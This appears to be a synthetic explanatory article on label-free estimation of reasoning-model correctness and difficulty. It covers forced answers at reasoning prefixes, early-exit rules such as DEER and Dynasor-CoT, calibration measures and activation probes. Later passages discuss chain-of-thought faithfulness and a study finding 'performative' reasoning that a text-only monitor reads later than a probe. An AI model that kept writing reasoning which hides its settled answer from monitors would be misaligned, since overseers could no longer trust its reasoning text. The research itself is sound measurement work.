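# Estimating a language model's reasoning difficulty and answer correctness without gold answers

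## What is being estimated, and what counts as label-free

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. On a benchmark, researchers compare its answers with known correct ones, called gold answers, and report the share it got right. In ordinary use there is no gold answer, so researchers have looked for other evidence of how likely an answer is to be correct and how hard a question is for the model. This evidence may be the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, agreement among several answers to the same question, the activations inside the network, or the text of the reasoning.

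These estimates inform several decisions, and a score that is useful for one can be worthless for another. A company that serves a reasoning model pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, so it would like to use tokens on the questions that need them, or pass a hard question to a stronger model. Developers select training questions by confidence. The person or program that receives an answer has to decide whether to trust it, and a program may act on an answer that no one has read.

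### One question, one attempt

In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, this problem: Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? Allen is now 11/18 of 162, or 99, so the gold answer is 109.

The model wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning. That text is the reasoning trace, and the trace together with its final answer is one attempt. Models usually draw each token at random from their own probabilities, so a second attempt at the same question can take another course and end in another answer. A prefix is the part of a trace from its start up to some chosen cut. Dong and colleagues cut this trace at seven points, closed the reasoning themselves and made the model answer at once, which yields a forced answer for each prefix:

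| Reasoning tokens kept | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The early answer, 99, is Allen's age today, so it lacks only the last step. Two other wrong answers follow, and the forced answer is right from 512 tokens on.

### Four things to estimate

The narrowest target is whether this attempt is correct. It is a yes or a no, and it belongs to one trace.

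*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's pass rate on a question as the probability that an attempt sampled from the model ends in the gold answer. The paper estimates this as the share of sampled attempts that are correct, which is imprecise when there are few attempts. It uses 50 attempts per question for the smaller models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B, which takes more compute to run. For a question with a true pass rate of one half, the standard error is about 0.07 with 50 attempts and 0.22 with five, so even a perfect predictor of the true pass rate would not exactly match the five-attempt estimates.

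Pass rate also depends on settings, such as how long the model may reason, and is easy to confuse with other measures of success. If a question has a pass rate of 0.3, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. But a majority vote over many attempts will fail on the same question if the wrong attempts all give the same answer.

In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) define population difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get a question wrong. Their group for mathematics has eight models, though a group can also consist of people, as in school testing. When they study one model's confidence, they count failures only among the other seven, so that the model's own failures don't enter both sides of the comparison. A single model's results can differ from the group's. Qwen3-8B,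 a smaller relative of the model above, solved a complex-number problem that six of the eight models failed, and missed a square-root exercise with a failure share of just one in eight.

Counting failures treats a failure by a weak model like a failure by a strong one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, object to this and use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty bᵢ, and sets the probability of a correct answer to σ(θⱼ − bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. This improves on plain counting less than the objection suggests, because in this one-parameter version, if every model tries every question equally often, two questions with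 the same number of failures get the same difficulty, whichever models failed them. The method does add a scale with meaningful spacing and a way to compare questions that partly different groups of models have tried.

The remaining notion of difficulty measures effort. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define a question's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest prefix of its reasoning trace from which it answers correctly. They split the trace into steps, force an answer before any reasoning and after each step, and take the first prefix whose forced answer matches the gold answer. For the ages problem, that prefix is 512 tokens long, though the true minimum could be anywhere from 385 to 512 because no answer was forced in between. They prefer this measure to the length of the whole trace because a model often keeps writing long after it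 could have answered.

The definition has awkward edges:

- Finding the prefix takes the gold answer, so its length is something to predict and cannot itself serve as a label-free score.
- If no prefix gives the right answer, the difficulty is undefined.
- A model can pass through the right answer and finish on a wrong one. The question then counts as easy, and the attempt still fails.
- Luck counts. On a question with four options, a blind guess before any reasoning is right a quarter of the time, and the difficulty comes out as zero.

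Caldarella and colleagues offer some evidence that early correct answers are not mostly random. If they were, models should lose them more often on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. On questions with images, models instead lost them on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though an answer from any single short prefix may still be correct partly by luck.

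### Where the gold answers come in

A method is label-free at use if it scores a new question without that question's gold answer, even if gold answers to other questions were used to build it.

Some methods use no labels at any stage. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that requires no training, in which a second model reads the answer and the score reflects how improbable or uncertain the answer's tokens are under that model. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard of no gold answers, no trained classifier and no external tool, which would rule out the second model. Its score follows the network's averaged activations from layer to layer and combines how far they move with how much their direction changes.

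That formula uses no gold answers, but gold answers did guide its design. The team first compared correct and incorrect answers from one model on four datasets, saw that the paths differed, and built the score on the difference. All four datasets are also among the six in the main test, though that test uses six other models. The method is still label-free in the usual sense, but its results are a little less independent of labels than the term suggests.

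Using a score to decide when to trust an answer or stop the reasoning requires a threshold, and the natural way to choose one is to look at questions with gold answers. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses signals that need no training on gold answers, such as the model's confidence in a forced answer. It uses a validation set with gold answers only to set the thresholds, so that the rate of errors from stopping early stays below a limit the user chooses.

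Other methods need gold answers for training. Lugoloobi and colleagues train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, on questions whose attempts they have already marked. The probe then scores a new question before the model writes anything. Dong and colleagues use gold answers to train a classifier on features of the forced answers and, on separate questions, to set its threshold. Their classifier predicts whether stopping now would lose a question that full reasoning would have got right. This differs from predicting correctness, because stopping on a wrong answer doesn't count as a loss if full reasoning would also have been wrong.

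A stopping policy set using gold answers from one group of questions does not always work on another. Dong and colleagues set their policies to lose at most 5% of questions. When they applied policies from one benchmark to another, losses exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs, and they needed gold answers from the new benchmark to get back under the limit. A method that is "label-free at use" therefore still requires the new questions to resemble the labeled ones.

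Testing any of these methods requires gold answers, even if the method itself is label-free. The standard measures take a confidence score and a judgement of correctness for each example (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Judging open-ended answers takes some work. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) used a grader model, which received the question, the gold answer and the response, to determine whether the two answers meant the same thing. A label-free method can run where no gold answers exist, but nobody can measure how well it works there.

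### Measuring how good a score is

Three measures recur in this research, and they reward different things.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often you would win a bet that the correct prediction in such a pair has the higher confidence. Suppose three correct attempts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct attempt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

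Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every correct answer ties with every incorrect one. A model can also have an AUROC of 1 and be badly calibrated, for example if it gives every correct answer 0.52 and every incorrect one 0.51.

Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If seven of ten answers at 0.9 confidence are right, and six of ten at 0.6, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.1. A model can bring this error to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though this doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the mean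 squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is harder to lower this way. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 0.7 gets a Brier score of 0.21, while a perfect forecaster would get 0.

Researchers disagree about whether to report ranking or calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the size of the scores. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, choose it for that reason, since the confidence a model states in words is often off-scale and agreement between attempts comes in coarse steps. With two attempts, for example, the share that give the leading answer can only be 0.5 or 1. Ranking is enough for deciding which questions get more computation under a fixed budget, but a user deciding whether to act on one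 answer needs a calibrated probability.

Pass rate and population difficulty are shares that can take many values, so researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation for them. It converts the values on each side to ranks, giving tied values their average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For example, if four questions have pass rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and a method scores them 30, 25, 26 and 2, only the middle two are out of order and the correlation is 0.8. Bao and colleagues applied the measure to their own target. They split the eight reference models into two groups of four and compared the groups' difficulty rankings, which correlated at 0.849 on one set of competition problems and at 0.519 on another. Given the second figure, difficulty for models may depend a good deal on which models are used.

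### Two questions with ten attempts each

All of these measures can make it unclear whether a score describes the question or the individual attempt. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A model attempts questions A and B ten times each, getting nine attempts right on A and one right on B. Every attempt at A scores 1 and every attempt at B scores 0, whether or not the answer is correct.

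Pooled AUROC mixes all twenty attempts. There are ten correct and ten incorrect ones, so there are 100 pairs:

| Correct attempt from | Incorrect attempt from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 1) | B (score 0) | 9 × 9 = 81 | win |
| A (score 1) | A (score 1) | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie |
| B (score 0) | B (score 0) | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie |
| B (score 0) | A (score 1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | loss |

Comparing each correct attempt with each incorrect one gives 81 wins, 18 ties and 1 loss. With half credit for ties, pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9. Within-question AUROC compares only correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. Every such pair is a tie, so it is 0.5 for both A and B. The score is therefore useful for deciding which question needs more attempts, but not for choosing which attempt to keep.

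Measuring calibration does not reveal the problem either. If the scores are read as probabilities, they are 1 where 90% of attempts are correct and 0 where 10% are correct, so the error is only 0.1 in each case.

As the pool grows to include more questions, a smaller share of its correct–incorrect pairs come from the same question. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an average of 99.05% of these pairs came from different questions. A pooled AUROC over a benchmark therefore almost entirely compares answers to different questions, and most signals do track differences between questions more closely than differences between attempts at the same question.

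To keep the two apart, Zhou and colleagues report both within-question AUROC and a cross-question C-index. The C-index is the share of question pairs with different pass rates in which the question with the higher pass rate also has the higher mean score, again with half credit for ties. For A and B it is 1. Within-question AUROC can be computed only when a model has both correct and incorrect attempts at a question. Of the 1,290 combinations of model and question in their data, 865 qualified. In the other 425, the model got the question right every time or wrong every time.

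## Forcing an answer partway through the reasoning

The forced answers to the ages problem showed how a model's answer can change as it reasons. Forcing an answer can also give the model's probability for each possible answer, which provides a confidence score without a gold answer.

### The procedure

1. Cut the trace at a chosen point and keep the prefix.
2. Close the reasoning, usually by adding the marker that the model writes when it moves from reasoning to its answer.
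3. Append a short phrase that makes an answer the natural continuation, such as "Final Answer:".
4. Record the answer the model gives, or the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.
5. Delete everything added since the cut, and let the model continue its reasoning from there.

The last step removes the forced answer from the trace. Otherwise, the model would read its own guess while writing the rest, and later forced answers would partly repeat earlier ones. Researchers who work from stored traces don't need this step, but a prefix saved as text may split into different tokens when the model reads it again. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) avoid this problem in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* by rebuilding each prefix from the stored token IDs.

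They also point out that a forced answer shows which answer the model can give when its reasoning is cut off, but doesn't show at what point the model decided on it. The model still does some computation while reading the answer phrase, and may work out the answer only then.

### The original purpose

The procedure comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who wanted to know whether the reasoning a model writes affects its answer or comes after the answer is already settled. They weren't trying to score answers in that paper, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If removing the end of the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model didn't need that part to reach it.

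Researchers gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a model with 175 billion parameters and sampled 100 reasoning traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, asked the model for the single most likely answer, and read the probabilities it gave to the option letters. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

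Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, was second only to AQuA in how much the answers depended on the reasoning, but the reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Later work criticises this kind of test as evidence about reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) notes that a reasoning trace can pass the test by changing the model's answer, even if it contains logical errors. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) objects that researchers have to design truncation tests separately for each setting. The first objection matters less for a confidence score, which can be useful even if the written reasoning is flawed. The second still applies, because where to cut the reasoning, which phrase to use to force an answer, and how to read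 out the result all depend on the kind of question.

### Turning forced answers into scores

With multiple-choice questions, the model's next token after the answer phrase should be an option letter. The model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. If zₖ is the logit of option k, the softmax over the options is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the options only. The highest of these probabilities is the simplest form of forced-answer confidence. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

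H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

It is 0 when one option has all the probability, and ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, when four options share it equally. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.) Suppose a model gives these probabilities at three cuts in one trace:

| Cut | A | B | C | D | Highest probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
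| Middle | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Late | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

At the middle cut, option A contributes 0.14 to the entropy and the other three options together contribute 0.45. The forced answer is A at all three cuts even though the probabilities change a lot, so recording only the answers would miss the change.

Entropy usually falls as the highest probability rises, but two distributions with the same highest probability can have different entropies. If A and B have 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If A has 0.5 and the other three options share the rest equally, it is 1.24. The entropy is lower in the first case because two options have zero probability. In one benchmark task, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues instead use answer entropy as a quantity for other methods to predict.

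*LIFT* (2025) compares cuts using the answer's log-probability given the full trace minus its log-probability given the prefix. If the late cut in the example is the end of the trace, the difference for answer A is ln(0.97/0.40) = 0.89 for the early cut and 0.13 for the middle one, so most of the gain comes between those two cuts. The score can be computed only after an attempt finishes, so it can't help decide when to stop.

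A softmax over the options also leaves out every other token. If the model gives A a probability of 0.0485 and each of the other three letters 0.0005, the softmax still gives A 0.97, although 95% of the model's probability is on other tokens. Carlon and colleagues guard against this by reporting the total probability of the valid options before rescaling. They also add up the probabilities of the different one-token spellings of each letter, such as A with and without a space before it.

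#### Longer answers

Most mathematical answers take several tokens, so there is no short list of options to compare. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), which describes a model that answers questions about videos, averages the log-probabilities of the L tokens in the answer:

s = (1/L) Σ ln p(tₗ | everything before tₗ).

exp(s) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer with token probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, it is 0.79. Without the averaging, long answers would score low simply because they have more probabilities to multiply.

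But averaging can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If a 20-token answer has one digit with probability 0.50 and every other token has probability 0.99, its score is still 0.957. The problem is smaller for short answers, and the first answers in *VideoAuto-R1* typically have fewer than ten tokens.

#### Agreement

Agreement scores need only the answers themselves. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, compare the forced answer yₖ at cut k with those in a window of the last w cuts:

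Cₖ = (1/w) × (the number of cuts in the window whose forced answer equals yₖ).

The count of matching answers includes the one from the current cut. In the ages problem, the first two forced answers are both 99, so a rule that requires two matching answers in a row would stop after 128 tokens with the wrong answer. A rule that requires three would stop at 1,024 tokens with the right answer, 109, but save only 36 of the 1,060 tokens.

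Researchers can also sample several forced answers from the same prefix and use the share that match the most common answer as a score. If eight out of ten samples give 109, the score is 0.8. This works even when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, but, like a pass rate, it is imprecise with few samples.

### Where to cut and what to append

Lanham and colleagues cut at the ends of sentences, which works well for traces of four sentences but would require a great many forced answers on a trace of several thousand tokens. Cutting at fixed intervals, such as every 64 tokens, is easy in any language, but a cut may fall in the middle of a calculation. Some studies cut at fixed percentages of the trace, which is possible only after the model has finished writing it, because its length isn't known until then.

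Another choice is to cut where the model changes direction. Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Alternatively" at these points. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, compared the two words on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using a 14-billion-parameter model. "Wait" divided a trace into about 15 pieces on average, and "Alternatively" into about five. "Wait" therefore gave their method more chances to stop, and it ended 88% of traces early, compared with 55% for "Alternatively". The average trace shrank by 33% with "Wait" and 27% with "Alternatively", but accuracy was slightly higher with "Alternatively", at 90.8% against 89.6%. Other languages need their own list of words.

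The answer phrase can be a question, as in Lanham and colleagues' test, or it can read like part of the trace. Fu and colleagues use "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the opening of an answer box. They say the exact wording isn't critical as long as it makes the model answer immediately. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, however, cautions that asking for only the answer may change how the model processes the question. The wording should therefore at least stay the same across the cuts and models being compared.

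Each forced answer also takes computation, because the model has to read the added phrase and write an answer that is usually discarded. A phrase and answer totaling 20 tokens, inserted every 64 tokens, would add nearly a third to the number of tokens processed. Some systems produce the forced answer in parallel with the continuing trace, which shortens the wait but still requires the extra computation.

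### Stopping when answers agree, or when confidence is high

Dynasor-CoT forces an answer at regular intervals, discards any that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm", and stops the reasoning after a set number of matching answers in a row. Fu and colleagues argue mathematically that as the run of matching answers grows, the answer converges to the one full reasoning would have given. That answer may be wrong, but stopping early still saves tokens without changing the outcome.

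*Reasoning Without Self-Doubt* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method uses up to 29% fewer tokens on three sets of competition problems without losing accuracy. Hao AI Lab, which developed the method, also reports an 81% saving, but only on the 1% of MATH-500 problems with the largest savings. On DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than the others tested, the method used 12% fewer tokens on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, and 24% fewer on an easier competition.

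DEER, the method of Yang, Si and colleagues, stops when confidence in a single forced answer is high. Whenever the model writes "Wait", DEER replaces the word with an answer phrase and computes

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the highest probability the model gives to any token at position i of the answer. The paper calls C a mean, and the formula shows that it is the geometric mean. If C exceeds 0.95, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise DEER removes the forced answer and the reasoning continues.

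One DEER example gives three corners of a parallelogram, (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), and asks for the sum of the coordinates of the fourth, whose first coordinate must be greater than 7. The model first finds (6, −1), and its forced answer has a confidence of 0.73. It then writes that 6 is not greater than 7, tries another method and gets the same point. The forced answer is now 10, with a confidence of 0.53. After pairing the corners differently, the model finds (8, 9), and the forced answer, 17, has a confidence of 0.9993, so DEER stops the reasoning. The confidence fell when the model found a contradiction and rose when it resolved it, though a wrong forced answer can also have very high confidence.

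Yang, Si and colleagues ran both methods on four sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, with Dynasor-CoT set to stop after three matching answers:

| Model | Tokens saved, Dynasor-CoT | Tokens saved, DEER | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy, Dynasor-CoT | Accuracy, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16% | 39% | 64.2% | 68.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 43% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
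| QwQ-32B | 7% | 19% | 82.6% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

DEER did better in this comparison, but DEER's developers ran the comparison and tested only one setting of Dynasor-CoT. Requiring two matching answers would have saved more tokens, at a greater risk of stopping too soon. DEER also lowered accuracy in some cases, which the averages don't show. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.1% to 57.6%.

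Stopping early can raise accuracy because models sometimes abandon a right answer or never finish. In one of the paper's examples, the model finds the right answer in its first piece of reasoning, then keeps checking two conflicting methods against each other until it reaches the length limit without answering.

DEER needs no training, and the paper reports that it works about equally well with any threshold between 0.90 and 0.97. The team found that range by comparing accuracy at different thresholds, which requires gold answers. In the terms used above, DEER is therefore label-free at use, but its threshold is not label-free throughout. The team also had to lower the threshold for a Llama-based model whose confidence was consistently low.

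### Forcing an answer before any reasoning

The earliest point to force an answer is before the model has written any reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests this on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The team gave the model an empty reasoning block followed by the opening of an answer, and compared the result with ten attempts that included full reasoning.

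The forced answer matched the most common answer after full reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. Full reasoning took 50 to 70 times as much compute but improved accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points.

The study also compared two ways of reading the forced answer. Probabilities taken directly from the model correlated at 0.982 with each answer's share of repeatedly sampled forced answers. A close match is expected, because the model draws its samples from those same probabilities, but it means that the direct readout can replace dozens of samples with less computation. The direct readout also revealed plausible answers that never appeared in 50 samples.

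Forecasts are often names or short phrases, so the team needed a substitute for a list of options. They took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the entropy. Then they divided the questions into thirds:

| Entropy of the forced answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
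| High | 9% | 13% |

A small classifier used the entropy and three related measures to decide which questions the model should answer immediately. This saved 30% to 47% of the tokens, and accuracy stayed within about one point of full reasoning.

These savings are larger when reasoning adds less to the forecasts. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, Carlon and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right with no reasoning and 76.8% with a full trace, so an answer forced before the reasoning is a poor substitute for the final one on questions like these.

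In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) adapted both stopping rules to decide, before any reasoning, whether a model should answer directly or reason in full. On graduate-level science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% with full reasoning. Dynasor-CoT, which relies on matching answers, skipped reasoning on 53% of the questions, and accuracy fell to 31.3%. DEER, which requires high confidence, skipped it on only 4%, which kept accuracy at 47.0% but saved just 2% of the tokens.

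### Code, long answers and format

Forced answers are harder to use when the answer is a computer program. The model may need hundreds of tokens to write one, so each forced answer takes a lot of compute, and a single uncertain line can have little effect on the average token probability. Agreement is also difficult to measure, because two programs can do the same thing with different variable names. When Fu and colleagues compare programs from separate attempts, they use a small model to group similar ones instead of looking for exact matches.

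Whether forcing an early answer works on code seems to depend a lot on the model. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025) say in *SpecExit* that a phrase such as "Final Answer is" works in mathematics but fails in coding, where the model goes on writing extra tokens. In their own tests on one coding benchmark, DEER made Qwen3-4B 38% slower and lowered its accuracy from 90.9% to 86.6%, but it made a Llama-based model 40% faster and raised its accuracy from 74.4% to 79.3%. Yang, Si and colleagues report that DEER cut tokens by 80% on three coding benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, with almost no change in accuracy.

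Shorter traces don't always save time on mathematics either. On grade-school problems, *SpecExit* found that DEER reduced Qwen3-4B's output by 32% but increased the total running time by 48%. *SpecExit* proposes a competing method, which creates a conflict of interest in this comparison. Yang, Si and colleagues measured 28% to 40% less waiting time with DEER, and 36% to 59% less when they ran the forced answers in parallel with the reasoning. Differences in models and software may explain part of the gap.

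The procedure can also fail because the model keeps reasoning after the marker that should end its reasoning. QwQ-32B sometimes did this, and Yang, Si and colleagues say this is why nearly every method they tried on that model produced only small savings.

Carlon and colleagues checked their readout on completed traces, where it matched the model's own answer 98.3% to 100% of the time. They also replaced each prefix with one of the same length from a different question, which lowered accuracy by about 18 points. The readout therefore depended on the content of the reasoning, not just the length of the text before the answer phrase. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the gains from longer prefixes mainly to relevant content.

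### Finished and unfinished traces

Cutting traces off at 2,048 tokens interrupts some in the middle of a calculation, while others have already ended. A completed trace often states its answer, so the model only has to repeat it. If one set of traces does better than another at the same cut, it may contain better reasoning or just more finished traces.

Carlon and colleagues studied this with two gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They took completed traces from the low and medium settings and cut the high-effort trace for the same question at the same length. Answers from the completed traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from the cut traces. But when they compared traces at 512 tokens, most of the advantage of lower effort came from finishing sooner. Among traces that were all still unfinished, the differences were smaller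 and didn't consistently favour lower or higher effort.

An instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early answer had a more even effect on Qwen3-14B. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from traces that had already finished with the right answer, whose share rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. In pairs where neither trace had finished, the concise version was still 2.7 points more accurate, so the instruction also seems to have improved the unfinished reasoning.

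Measuring accuracy only on unfinished traces creates a different problem, because the set of questions changes as the cut moves later. By 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on the graduate-level science questions were still running. Accuracy on the unfinished traces can stay flat or fall while accuracy over all the questions rises. Carlon and colleagues therefore keep the model's own answer for every trace that ended before the cut, force an answer only for the others, and report how many were still running.

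## Whether forced-answer confidence shows correctness or only commitment

A forced answer can match the model's answer at the end of the trace without matching the gold answer, and vice versa. Commitment is the point from which the forced answer no longer changes, whether or not it is right. In the ages problem, the model committed somewhere between 385 and 512 tokens, and its answer was right.

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and its forced answers never change after the first cut. A method that reads the forced answer at that cut would predict the final answer every time, and stopping there would not lower accuracy. But 40% of the answers would still be wrong. A method can therefore save many tokens without giving any evidence about correctness.

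### Predicting the model's own final answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early in a trace they could predict the model's final answer. They studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option questions from two datasets. MMLU-Redux has 5,280 exam questions across 57 subjects, most of which need only recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

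They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from a prefix:

- The forced answer, with a softmax over the four option letters.
- An attention probe, which reads the activations at every token of the prefix, learns how much weight to give each token, and gives a probability for each option.
- A monitor, which is another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that reads only the text. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question and tell it to reply "N/A" if the text doesn't yet lean towards an option.

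In this comparison, a prediction counts as accurate if it matches the model's final answer, even when that answer is wrong.

The probe worked only when it could combine tokens. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, it predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with 32% for a probe that read one token at a time. An attention probe trained on random labels got 28%, about chance. This suggests that the probe found information already in the activations rather than working out the answers itself.

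On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that the probe can already decode.

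Some of the gap on MMLU may come from the monitor's instructions. When a model begins by restating all four options, that text doesn't indicate which one it will choose, so the instructions require the monitor to output "N/A" even if it could have guessed the answer from the question.

#### Why recall questions settle early

A recall question asks for a fact that the model may have stored in its weights. The model can retrieve it while reading the question, and the probes predicted the final answer better than chance before any reasoning began. In a question with several steps, each step needs the result of the one before. The model can do only limited computation per token, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. No option has a clear lead until the model has the result that decides between them.

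The results for models of different sizes fit this explanation. On MMLU, the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost from the start of the reasoning trace. For a related 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A question that one model can answer from memory may require another to reason through it.

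Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces show that a probe's high confidence partway through is not always final. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave the same option more than 90% confidence throughout. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe's confidence in one option climbed to 90%, but at step 38 the model's text identified a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer.

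The written reasoning also changed direction less often when the probe's confidence stayed high. In the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, the reasoning changed direction 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. The researchers found no reliable pattern in whether these changes came before or after a shift in the probe's confidence.

#### What the early-exit result shows

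Boppana and colleagues then stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence in one option reached 95%, and took that option as the answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of performance and used 50% fewer tokens.

This is the only one of their experiments that scores answers against gold answers. It uses the probe's confidence rather than the forced answer's. The probe was trained to predict the model's final answer, so 95% confidence means an estimated 95% chance that the model will finish on that option. The result shows that stopping early rarely makes the model miss a question it would otherwise have got right, but it doesn't show how often a confident answer is right.

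### When the answer stops changing

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer before any reasoning and after every sentence. If the forced answers are A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, they locate the last change at

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁,

and set t* to −1 if the answer never changes. All the reasoning after step t* + 1 leaves the forced answer as it was. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, they found:

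| Task | Traces where the answer never changes | Tokens after the last change | Share of reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 555 | 36% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 847 | 43% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 148 | 65% |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 647 | 41% |

The paper's headline figure is that the answer changes in only 32% of queries. This average covers very different tasks and would be much higher without the tool questions, where the answer almost never changes.

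The last change is also sensitive to noise, because the forced answer sometimes changes and returns within a few sentences. Multiple-choice traces averaged two of these brief flips, and a single one near the end makes the model seem to commit late. The researchers therefore also tried counting a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences, which raised the number of tokens after the last change in multiple-choice traces from 555 to 867.

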